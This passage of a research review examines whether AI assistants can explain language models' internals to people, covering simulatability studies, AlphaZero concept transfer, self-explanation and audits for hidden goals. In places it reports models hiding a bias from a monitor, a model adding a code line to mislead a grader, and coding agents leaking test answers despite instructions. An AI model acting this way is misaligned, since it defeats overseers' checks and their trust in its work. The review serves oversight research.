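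Behaviour that nobody planted is more realistic but harder to label. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which decided on them. Training rewarded the summarising model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been planning to hide the bias, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people.

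Smith and colleagues suggest telling strategic deception from habit by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. They leave open whether a detector tested on simple deception would also catch strategic deception. In 2025 they saw no way to check, because researchers lacked examples they could confidently call strategic.

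The line "No_macro_used=True", which Mythos added to its code, is a possible example of concealed behaviour that nobody planted. Explanations of the model's activations describe an attempt to mislead a grader, but they can't show whether the model did this strategically or out of habit. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the grader reads every line of the code, or that there is no grader, and checking whether it still adds the line.

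## Do people end up understanding the target better?

Most of the audits ended when an agent submitted a correct description of the target. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone understands the target better. People understand it better only if they can now predict its behavior in cases where they couldn't before.

### Testing what a person has learned

The usual test, which researchers call simulatability, compares how well people forecast the target's outputs with and without an explanation. If people forecast 78 of 100 answers correctly with an explanation and 74 without one, the gain is only four points.

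People can get better at forecasting without learning anything about the internals, as in the invented case of the highlighted commas. A stricter test therefore also has them predict the effect of an intervention, such as swapping another state's features into the Dallas question.

A more practical test is whether people find faults faster or more often. The human teams that audited a version of Claude took a test of this kind. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch more of a system's mistakes, and counts an explanation that makes people trust a wrong answer as a failure. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet.

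One of the agenda's examples shows how much an explanation's usefulness depends on the reader. A patient has a cough and breathlessness after a long flight, and an AI system diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation reveals that the system ignored the flight, and the agenda suggests jet lag as the more likely diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who took the explanation as a hint towards jet lag would make a dangerous mistake, despite having learned something true about the system.

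Any of these tests can also record how confident people are. An explanation that makes them more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate leaves them worse off.

### A model that teaches people about itself

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that a cooperative language model should teach people about itself, so that the target is also the assistant. Their proposal has three components:

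- **Proactive assistance:** the model offers clarifications and suggests what to explore, instead of only answering questions.
- **Multi-turn interaction:** the person builds up an understanding over a long conversation.
- **Mutual mental models:** the model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and the person forms a better picture of the model.

A good teacher finds out what a student already knows and sets tasks slightly beyond it. A chess program that could talk might similarly notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and design puzzles to match.

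Such a method is hard to evaluate because the person is part of it. Two people who ask different questions get different explanations, and the model may answer the same question differently the next time. If one group learns more than another, the cause could be the method, the questions or the people. Kim and colleagues suggest testing each person on new cases after the conversation. For example, someone who has discussed how the model rates answers could predict its ratings of some new ones, and the researchers could compare those predictions with the actual ratings. They also suggest having the model write a summary at the end that other people can check.

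They acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can't always state the rules of their own grammar. They hope a person's questions will help both the person and the model work out the reasons. This could happen, but the two could also convince each other of a neat but false explanation, so the test on new cases is especially important.

One objection is that the model may not cooperate. Kim and colleagues largely concede this, writing that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model and that methods which inspect the internals directly may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. The third component also carries a risk, because a model that is good at tracking what people believe is better equipped to mislead them.

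Kim and colleagues reply by proposing "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question the model while altering its internals. For example, they might switch off a circuit and ask the model to explain what changed. Neurosurgeons similarly talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. Kim and colleagues expect that a deceptive model would find it difficult to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers can see.

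I think this is worth trying, but it is weaker than it sounds. A mismatch between a model's statements and its internals doesn't mean that it is lying. Claude's account of carrying the 1, for example, was wrong but probably not a lie. The researchers would also need to read the internals correctly to notice a mismatch, which is the problem they wanted help with. People find it hard to keep up a false story under questioning, but the proposal includes no experiment to show that language models do too.

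### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The most direct test of whether people can learn from a network's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and is stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for ideas that people don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles.

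Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the activations *z*⁺ along a continuation that it preferred and *z*⁻ along one that it rejected. They then looked for a direction *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that gives the preferred continuation the higher score at each step:

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻.

Each such direction is a candidate concept, and most candidates were not useful for teaching. The researchers tested them by training an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time, on positions that exemplify the concept. They then checked whether this student agreed with the final version more often on new positions. Requiring a student that didn't already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that could be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's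 games than from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

Each grandmaster first attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

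| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still stand better. That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play and two of four afterwards.

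The improvement is encouraging, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than reported. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This standard error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and any set of whole-number changes with this split and average would have a standard error of at least 0.3.

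Schut and colleagues compared their student network with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no control group for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may therefore simply have learned that surprising moves tend to work in these puzzles. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for surprising moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

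The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Since a player can know what AlphaZero would do and disagree with it, asking them what AlphaZero would play would have been a better test of whether they understood the program.

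A person can also match the target's answer without understanding the reasons for it. One concept involved playing for space while short of material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of these puzzles before any teaching, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle because the opponent had a reply that would keep the extra material. The researchers concluded that the grandmaster had not learned the concept. The first answer had apparently matched AlphaZero's for different reasons.

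The four grandmasters may have learned a partial model of how AlphaZero plays, but it's less clear that they learned one of its internals. Nobody asked them to predict the effect of an intervention. Schut and colleagues showed that strengthening a direction in AlphaZero's activations can make it play more in line with a concept, but they showed this for strategic themes that people had already named.

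The 2023 version suggests a more interactive lesson, in which players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. This would let them find out why it rejected their ideas. Kim and colleagues later proposed something close to this.

### Explanations for people who aren't specialists

Grandmasters can learn from examples alone because they know the game very well. Most people who need to understand a language model lack comparable expertise and will need explanations in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that provides them. The application analyses which words of the prompt influenced the output of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, which kind of task the model's activations resemble, and which features and connections led to the answer. A second, larger model generates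 plain-language explanations from the resulting charts.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers for people with less experience.

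The data can't support much of a conclusion either way. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Novices got less than half a question wrong out of nine on average, which left little room for experience to raise scores. The questions may have been easy, since scores were near perfect even though participants found one of the charts confusing. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context. Most importantly, the study reports no scores from people who saw the charts without the explanations, so we can't measure how much the explanations improved understanding.

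ELIA also checks its own explanations by splitting them into separate claims and comparing each with the underlying data. Across all the pages, 628 of 667 claims passed. This is useful for catching wrong numbers, but for more general claims, the same model that wrote the explanation judges whether they are plausible. It accepted one claim about what OLMo-2's early layers do partly because this was "a well-established general principle". A reader would take that claim as a finding about OLMo-2 on this prompt, but the checker had relied partly on what people generally believe about language models.

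### Predicting a model with and without its explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studied a different kind of explanation but does include the missing comparison. It showed people a yes-or-no question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", and the answer given by a "robot", which was GPT-4. People then predicted the robot's answer to a slightly different question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it, and were told not to give their own answer to the question. The study used 50 questions with seven variations each.

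People's predictions were more accurate with explanations. People always got the explanation when they saw the question for the second time, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the question again. But the reasons they wrote down suggest that they did use the explanation.

But these were GPT-4's own accounts of its answers, not readings of its internals, and even an unfaithful account can help readers predict what GPT-4 will answer next. Readers can learn from an explanation that mentions a cheetah's top speed which facts GPT-4 is likely to use in its next answer. They can then predict that answer without knowing how the network computed it.

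Hong and Roth also asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings can reveal misplaced confidence if researchers examine wrong predictions separately. If an explanation raises confidence from 3 to 4 on right and wrong predictions alike, it has made people surer without helping them tell which predictions to trust. People already tend to trust automated advice too much, so every study of this kind should report confidence separately for right and wrong predictions.

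There is therefore very little direct evidence. The chess study and ELIA are about internals but have no control group, and Hong and Roth make a comparison but don't study internals. None of the three shows that an AI assistant's account of a language model's internals helps people predict what that model will do.

### Language models as substitute readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model in place of the human reader. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) took this furthest. The researchers had coding agents invent new kinds of statistical model for tables of data, meant to predict well and be easy to understand from their printed descriptions. To measure how easy each one was to understand, they had GPT-4o read only the description and answer questions about what the statistical model would do. There were 200 such tests, and the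 researchers held back 157 to check the results.

A simple description might be the equation

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

A task that is easy for a language model may be hard for a person, and vice versa. In the paper's example, the language model could predict that the output is 5.97 when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, but it failed when asked which value of x₀ would produce a given output. Anyone who remembers school algebra could find that value by rearranging the equation. But many people would probably lose track of an equation with 20 inputs that a language model could handle.

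Using a language model's score as a target also caused problems. The researchers had told the coding agents not to write the test answers into the descriptions, but some did anyway. This became clear when those descriptions scored much worse on the held-back tests. A subtler problem is that some of the new models print a simplified equation but run a more exact calculation underneath. One of them can show a single slope for an input whose real effect changes direction or steepness. This makes the description easier to use but less faithful to what the model computes.

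Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85, so the results don't depend much on which language model does the reading. But three language models can agree with one another and still differ from people. Singh and colleagues designed their descriptions for AI agents and say it is unclear how well the score reflects what people would understand.

A substitute reader may also make little use of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. With no explanation and no examples of the classifier's behaviour, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets.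 They must therefore have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes on those datasets (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%), presumably because the same texts mislead both.

Adding explanations then changed little. One classifier had to choose between dentist, physician and surgeon. One method described a concept relevant to dentists with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both sets of explanations led to the same average score of 0.712. Explanations helped more on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, so Poché and colleagues don't claim that language models ignore them altogether.

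Earlier researchers had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the occupations with labels such as "Class 0", so that the reader would need the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested this approach with an explanation that only revealed which occupation each label stood for. This explanation beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend including an explanation like this in every test, using several language models as readers, and choosing more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

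The gain also depends on which language model reads the explanations. Hong and Roth ran their test on two language models as well as on people. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 0.31 and the stronger model's by about 0.15, because the stronger model could already predict more without them. Before seeing any explanations, the weaker model scored only 0.405 on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than chance. Because it could decline to guess, part of its gain may have come from guessing more often. Neither figure measures how much a particular person would gain.

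*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a substitute for people that is even closer to the target. It trains two models with the target's architecture to imitate the target, one with explanations and one without, and measures the difference in their accuracy. The paper justifies this by citing earlier work in which such scores correlated with people's judgements of how useful an explanation was. But people can judge an explanation useful without predicting the target any better, and they don't share its architecture.

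Language models that stand in for human readers may also lack some human weaknesses. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers from explanations, and rewriting the explanations in more fluent prose did not reliably improve its predictions. People might respond differently, since they easily mistake a convincing explanation for a correct one, and a test with a language model as the reader could miss this mistake.

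Substitute readers are still useful for cheaply discarding bad explanations before a human study. Kim and colleagues recommend them for such early feedback but insist that the aim is to teach real people.

The human study would not have to be very large. One group could read only the target's transcripts, a second could also get an assistant's account of its internals, and a third could get a false but equally fluent account. Everyone would forecast new outputs, predict the effects of interventions and rate their confidence. The third group would show whether people can tell a true account from a false one, or just become more confident whenever they have something to read. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take roughly 350 independent forecasts per group, or about 18 people making 20 forecasts each. It would take more in practice, because forecasts by the same person, or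 about the same question, are not fully independent.

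## Does the assistant need to be simpler than the target, or separate from it?

If people can't always tell a true account of the target from a false one, the choice of assistant matters a lot. One safeguard is to choose an assistant whose behaviour is easier to predict. It could be weaker or narrower than the target, trained on one measurable task, tested for a long time and no longer updated, or developed separately from the target. Each of these properties helps in some way, but most also make the assistant worse at explaining the target.

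### Which has been more capable, the assistant or the target

A weaker assistant is less able to plan a deception or find a loophole in its instructions, but it probably also misses more. Researchers have mostly avoided this trade-off. In the main experiments on language models, the assistant was usually either more capable than the target or a copy of it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a target with other models as assistants for that same target.

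| Study | Assistant | Target | More capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-2 XL | Assistant |
| Haklay and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, among others | Assistant |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B | Assistant |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, audit | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a decoder copied from the target | Altered version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Assistant |
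| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rhyming couplet | Decoder copied from the target | Claude Opus 4.6 | Equal |
| Huang and colleagues | Copy of the target with an adapter | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Equal |
| Li and colleagues | The target itself, close relatives, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Equal, or the assistant |

None of these studies used a weak assistant to interpret a frontier model, which is what someone who distrusts the newest models would want to do. The most capable target in the table is Claude Opus 4.6, and its decoder started as a copy of the same model.

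Results with strong assistants aren't very encouraging for weak ones. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-2 XL but still described most of its neurons poorly. Scores also fell as the targets got larger, which may be because an assistant needs to be much more capable than its target, or because larger models have neurons that are harder to describe. Researchers could find out by having assistants of several strengths describe targets of several sizes. If only the capability gap matters, a small assistant should describe a small target as well as a large assistant describes a large one.

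A weak assistant could still be useful where people can test its claims, because a wrong label does little harm if a causal test catches it. Omissions are a bigger problem, because testing the assistant's claims doesn't reveal what it left out.

### Narrow, scored and frozen assistants

A narrow assistant can surprise people in fewer ways, but someone has to decide in advance what it should look for. Chalnev's linear probes classified activations better than written explanations did, but each probe detects only the property a researcher chose for it.

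Training an assistant on one measurable task gives people a score to check. Huang and colleagues chose to train their decoder to predict the target's behaviour partly because anyone can compare a prediction with what the target does. They also point out that general-purpose models have no special training for interpretability. But a better score on the task doesn't always mean a better explanation. With more training text, the decoder kept getting better at predicting what came next, while the interpretability of its concepts levelled off after about 100 million tokens. In one run, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use until the researchers added a term to the training objective to revive them.

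A frozen assistant's test results stay valid only for the same job, and the job changes whenever developers update the target. An assistant that changes along with the target has a different problem. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes models that learned to explain an earlier version of themselves, but whose explanations ended up matching their own current behaviour better than the earlier version's. This is useful if a model is reporting on itself, since its reports may stay accurate as it changes. But if a decoder started as a copy of the target, training changes the copy, which might then describe itself instead of the target.

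### How well a model explains itself

The disadvantage of using an assistant with a separate origin from the target is easier to measure. Li and colleagues tested the "privileged access hypothesis", that a model trained to explain its own internals will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

The main target was Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. Each explainer received a direction from the target's activations in place of a word in its prompt, and had to describe the kind of text that activates that direction. The explainers learned from features that a sparse autoencoder had found and an automated method had labelled. Even the self-explainer was, strictly speaking, a separate copy of the target, because training changed the explainer but not the target.

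The researchers then tested the explainers on 1,550 held-out features. A language model rated how closely each description matched the existing label, and the table shows these ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. A harder test used whole activations from ordinary text, which none of the explainers had trained on. The score for this test, like OpenAI's, is the correlation between real and simulated activations, but the table multiplies it by 100.

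| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

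Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the target, but it explained the target less well than the target explained itself. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needed a conversion from the target's activations to its own. When the researchers trained this conversion beforehand, the larger model did much better, though it still trailed the target by a wide margin on whole activations. It came close to the target on new features, and when the researchers scored those features by correlation instead, the two models tied at about 45.

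An assistant that looks up the most similar known feature and reuses its label is about as predictable as an assistant can be, since anyone can see why it gave a particular answer. On new features, this method scored about 18 points lower than self-explanation. But on whole activations, it beat both Qwen3-8B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. If an assistant can't read the target's activations well, its general ability may not help much.

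Self-explanation also needed less data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71–89% of its final scores, depending on the test. Qwen3-8B reached 24–66% of its final scores, which were also lower than Llama's. This matters because each new target needs new labels.

The labels were often poor. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed 43.5% of the failures to bad labels, compared with about 27% to ordinary mistakes by the explainer. One feature that activates on phrases like "rather than" had a label about computational and algorithmic terms, though the explainer correctly described it as indicating comparisons or contrasts.

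### Predicting the results of experiments

The same researchers had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predict the results of two experiments on themselves and on each other. In the first, the target is given "Paris is the capital of", but its activations at one word are replaced with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. In the second, the target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts what the target would answer without the hint.

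| Target | Explainer | Correct, replaced activations | Correct, removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model could explain it, but only after training. Without training, Qwen3-8B got 5% right in the first experiment and 9% in the second. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had worded the hint so that removing it changed the answer about half the time.

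Much of these models' advantage may come from their similarity to the target rather than an ability to look inward. When Li and colleagues withheld the activation in the first experiment, Qwen3-8B still predicted 59.9% of its own results and Llama-3.1-8B predicted 45.2%. Both did better than the outsider that had the activation, so at least half of their advantage didn't depend on reading it. In the second experiment, no explainer received any activations. A copy of Qwen3-8B has the same knowledge as the original and tends to get the same questions wrong, so it can probably predict the original's answer by working out its own.

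Similarity to the target also explains much of the result on describing activations. The models most closely related to the target explained it about as well as it explained itself. When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, its chat version scored 57.1 on new features, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) interprets such findings as a consequence of architecture, because a model already works in its own representations, while any other model first has to learn to translate them. The large gain that Llama-3.1-70B got from a pre-trained conversion fits this view. If that view is right, a separate assistant could make up at least some of the difference with a better translation and more training data.

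Studies disagree about whether a model has an advantage over other models in explaining its own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared a model's explanations of its answers with those of a model from another family that had given the same answers. Language models from outside both families predicted the first model's behaviour better when given its own explanations, even when the other explainer was the stronger model.

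*Would this change your answer?* reports the opposite. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. Barez and colleagues cite another negative result, in which models were no better at predicting the setting that controls the randomness of their own output than at predicting the same setting for other models. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks but isn't universal or reliable.

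The advantage is therefore clearest when the assistant has to interpret raw activations. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour may lose little by choosing a separate assistant. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) notes that accurate explanations of behaviour may not require activations.

### Access and independence

An assistant that closely resembles the target interprets its internals better, so developers usually start decoders from a copy of the target. But the copy also starts with whatever the target has learned, including any hidden goal.

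Suppose two assistants each miss a hidden goal in 20% of audits. If their errors are independent, both will miss it in 4%. If one is nearly a copy of the other, both could miss it in close to 20%, and the second adds almost nothing. For the same reason, an assistant that shares the target's blind spots is a poor check on the target.

A close relative of the target may be a good compromise. Llama-3-8B explained its successor with no measurable loss, so an auditor might use a version of the target from before the suspect training. Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment with secret words also supports this, since an oracle trained on the original Qwen found the word far more often than one trained on a model with the same secret. An earlier version won't help if the problem comes from training that both versions share.

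A model from another developer would be more independent of the target, though perhaps less so than it seems. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that separately trained models develop some of the same features and circuits. To the extent that they do, the outside model will be able to interpret the target more easily but will also share more of its blind spots.

If the work is split, no single assistant needs to be both simpler than the target and separate from it. A copy of the target can propose what an activation means, and a separate system or a person can run the causal test, which doesn't require reading the activation in the same way. Independence matters more for the test, because a mistaken proposal can still fail it.

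### When the target knows things that people don't

Even an honest and accurate assistant might not be enough if the target has learned things that people can't learn in time. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this argument with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show. Its developers also train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the system knows, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

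The reporter could learn to translate the system's knowledge honestly, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would say. Both reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so human-labelled examples don't favour the honest one. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the second reporter will say that the diamond is safe.

One proposed solution is to have AI assistants improve people's understanding. People who have learned about new ways to tamper with the vault can correctly label cases that used to fool them. Training will then penalise a reporter that predicts the judgement of an uninformed person, because it gets those cases wrong. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and describe their findings as well as they can.

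They object that the vault's system and people learn by different methods, which need not reach the same knowledge with the same effort. The system learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, while people learn through experiments, arguments and explanations. For example, the researchers compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could be far more expensive to train.

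Suppose that training the vault's system takes 100 units of computation, and its developers can use 10 more for oversight without falling behind their competitors. If assistants would need 500 units to teach people everything the system has learned, people will learn only part of it. The reporter can then learn to give the answers these better-informed people would give, which will be right in every case they can judge. But the system might exploit a fact about transistors that nobody has learned, and corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The reporter would then still answer that the diamond is safe.

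This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, because they worry that methods that work on human-level systems could stop working soon after systems pass that level. The argument shows that teaching people isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't estimate how often it would fail. The chess study is slight evidence that teaching can work, since grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero after studying about a dozen positions each.

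### Settling for a narrow question

People may not need to know everything the target knows. A partial model could be enough for a narrow question, and Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions with clear answers.

But answering a narrow question can take broad knowledge. In the example with the transistors, people can't correctly answer even a question as simple as "Is the diamond in the room?" Tampering that nobody has thought of could take the vault outside a partial model's stated range without anyone noticing.

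Partial models are safer for questions that people can settle by intervening. For example, if an assistant says that a hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer, someone can check by deleting the hint and asking again. They don't need to know how Qwen3-8B chose its answer.

### Dividing the work among assistants

Another reply is that no single assistant, or person, has to understand the whole target. Several proposals for supervising capable AI systems, including debate and iterated amplification, break a task into smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge the smallest ones directly. This could suit weak assistants, which may be able to handle a small part of a task even if they can't handle all of it.

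Small errors add up, however. The largest circuit in Haklay and colleagues' study has 64 components. If an assistant describes each one correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 64 descriptions are correct is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. Some conclusions will hold despite a few wrong descriptions, but a single error can undermine a conclusion that depends on every step in a chain.

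An accurate description of a system's parts can also leave out how they connect, as the sparse autoencoder's features did in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5. Dividing the work among assistants doesn't answer the argument about computation, because Christiano and colleagues already assume that proposals of this kind succeed. Every additional assistant uses more computation, and the total might still exceed what developers have available.

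### Judging work that one couldn't do

The most promising reply is that recognising a correct explanation is often easier than finding it. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code. Working out the universe's rules from the inside might have taken us tens of thousands of years. If we could watch the code run, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, and the right match might seem obvious once we found it.

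They still don't accept this as a solution. They want a procedure for checking that a match is correct in any network that people might face, and nobody has described one. In the worst case, no part of the network corresponds to a diamond.

How much easier checking is depends on the claim. According to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, alignment research is easiest to evaluate when experiments or formal methods provide feedback. Experiments can often test claims about single features and circuits, but no single test could confirm that a model has no hidden goal.

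*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that people who can't judge a piece of work can't safely delegate it. It starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain why this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks a more capable or more honest expert wouldn't solve the problem, because the client's ignorance is holding the project back.

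In one of his examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and reports, correctly, that it is only working out what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and that they can trust its answer. But a model that is only continuing text hasn't assessed the plan, so its answer is no evidence that the plan is good. A more accurate assistant wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the description of the internals was already correct.

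Wentworth adds that clients like this can't tell good experts from bad ones and often don't notice when the work has gone wrong, so they can't improve through trial and error. Better interfaces can prevent some mistakes, but the designer has to know which mistakes to expect.

A reviewer replies under the essay that Wentworth underrates how much easier it is to understand an idea than to invent it. If understanding were usually no easier, someone who solved the alignment problem would have as much trouble convincing others as someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still doubts that an assistant trained to explain things people can test would be equally good at explaining things they can't. People routinely succeed in delegating work they couldn't do themselves, though usually in fields where failures eventually become visible.

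Causal tests weaken Wentworth's objection, because they let people find some failures without being experts in what the assistant does. Expertise also isn't always enough, since the specialists came up with the doubtful "previous-token head" label. But no test of the internals would have corrected the boss in Wentworth's example, who needed to understand what the finding implied.

Researchers could measure how serious this problem is with a method called sandwiching. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but experts can still mark the results. Participants then do the task with help from the model but not from the experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) describes an early sandwiching experiment, in which people answered difficult questions with help from a language model. The results supported earlier evidence that people benefit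 from such help. In a version for interpretability, non-specialists could study an unpublished circuit with an assistant's help, and the people who analysed the circuit could mark the non-specialists' conclusions.

Wentworth thinks people can delegate without first becoming full experts. He expects a client who understands somewhat more to do somewhat better, as long as the extra knowledge doesn't make them overconfident. A boss who had considered ways a model can fail other than deception would have been more likely to notice the mistake. So a partial model can be useful beyond the question it was built to answer, because it also helps people judge the next explanation they receive.

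## What goes wrong when people rely on these explanations, and what guards against it?

People usually read an explanation of a model's internals to make a decision, such as whether to release the model. An audit that finds nothing may reassure them too much, and an assistant may repeat one mistake across millions of labels. The model being studied or the assistant may give a misleading report, and developers may train a model until its explanations look harmless. Researchers have proposed safeguards against all of these problems, but none is complete.

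### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model hides an unwanted behaviour. They search for it and find nothing. How much this should reassure them depends on how often such a search succeeds when there is something to find. If that rate is *s*, and the search never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model still hides the behaviour is

0.1(1 − s) / (0.1(1 − s) + 0.9).

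In AuditBench, the agent succeeded 58% of the time with its best tool and 35.5% of the time with chat alone. If 10% of models hide something, a failed search at those rates lowers the chance that a model is hiding something to about 4.5% with the tool and 6.7% with chat alone. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would hide something, and the search with the tool would find 58 of them. The other 42 would pass along with the 900 harmless models, so about one in 22 of the models that passed would still be hiding something.

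The real figures are probably worse, because the calculation assumes that each search ends in a single verdict. AuditBench's agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, but auditors of a real model would have to work out which guess to believe. The agent would also submit ten guesses about a harmless model, so some false alarms are likely. If auditors wrongly flagged 20% of harmless models, a model they cleared would still have a 5.5% chance of hidden behaviour, and only 24% of the models they flagged would actually have it.

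The success rate also depends on how the model acquired the behaviour, which auditors usually don't know. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents and about 31% on models trained on example conversations. If a search found nothing, the chance of hidden behaviour would be 1.6% at the higher success rate and 7.1% at the lower one.

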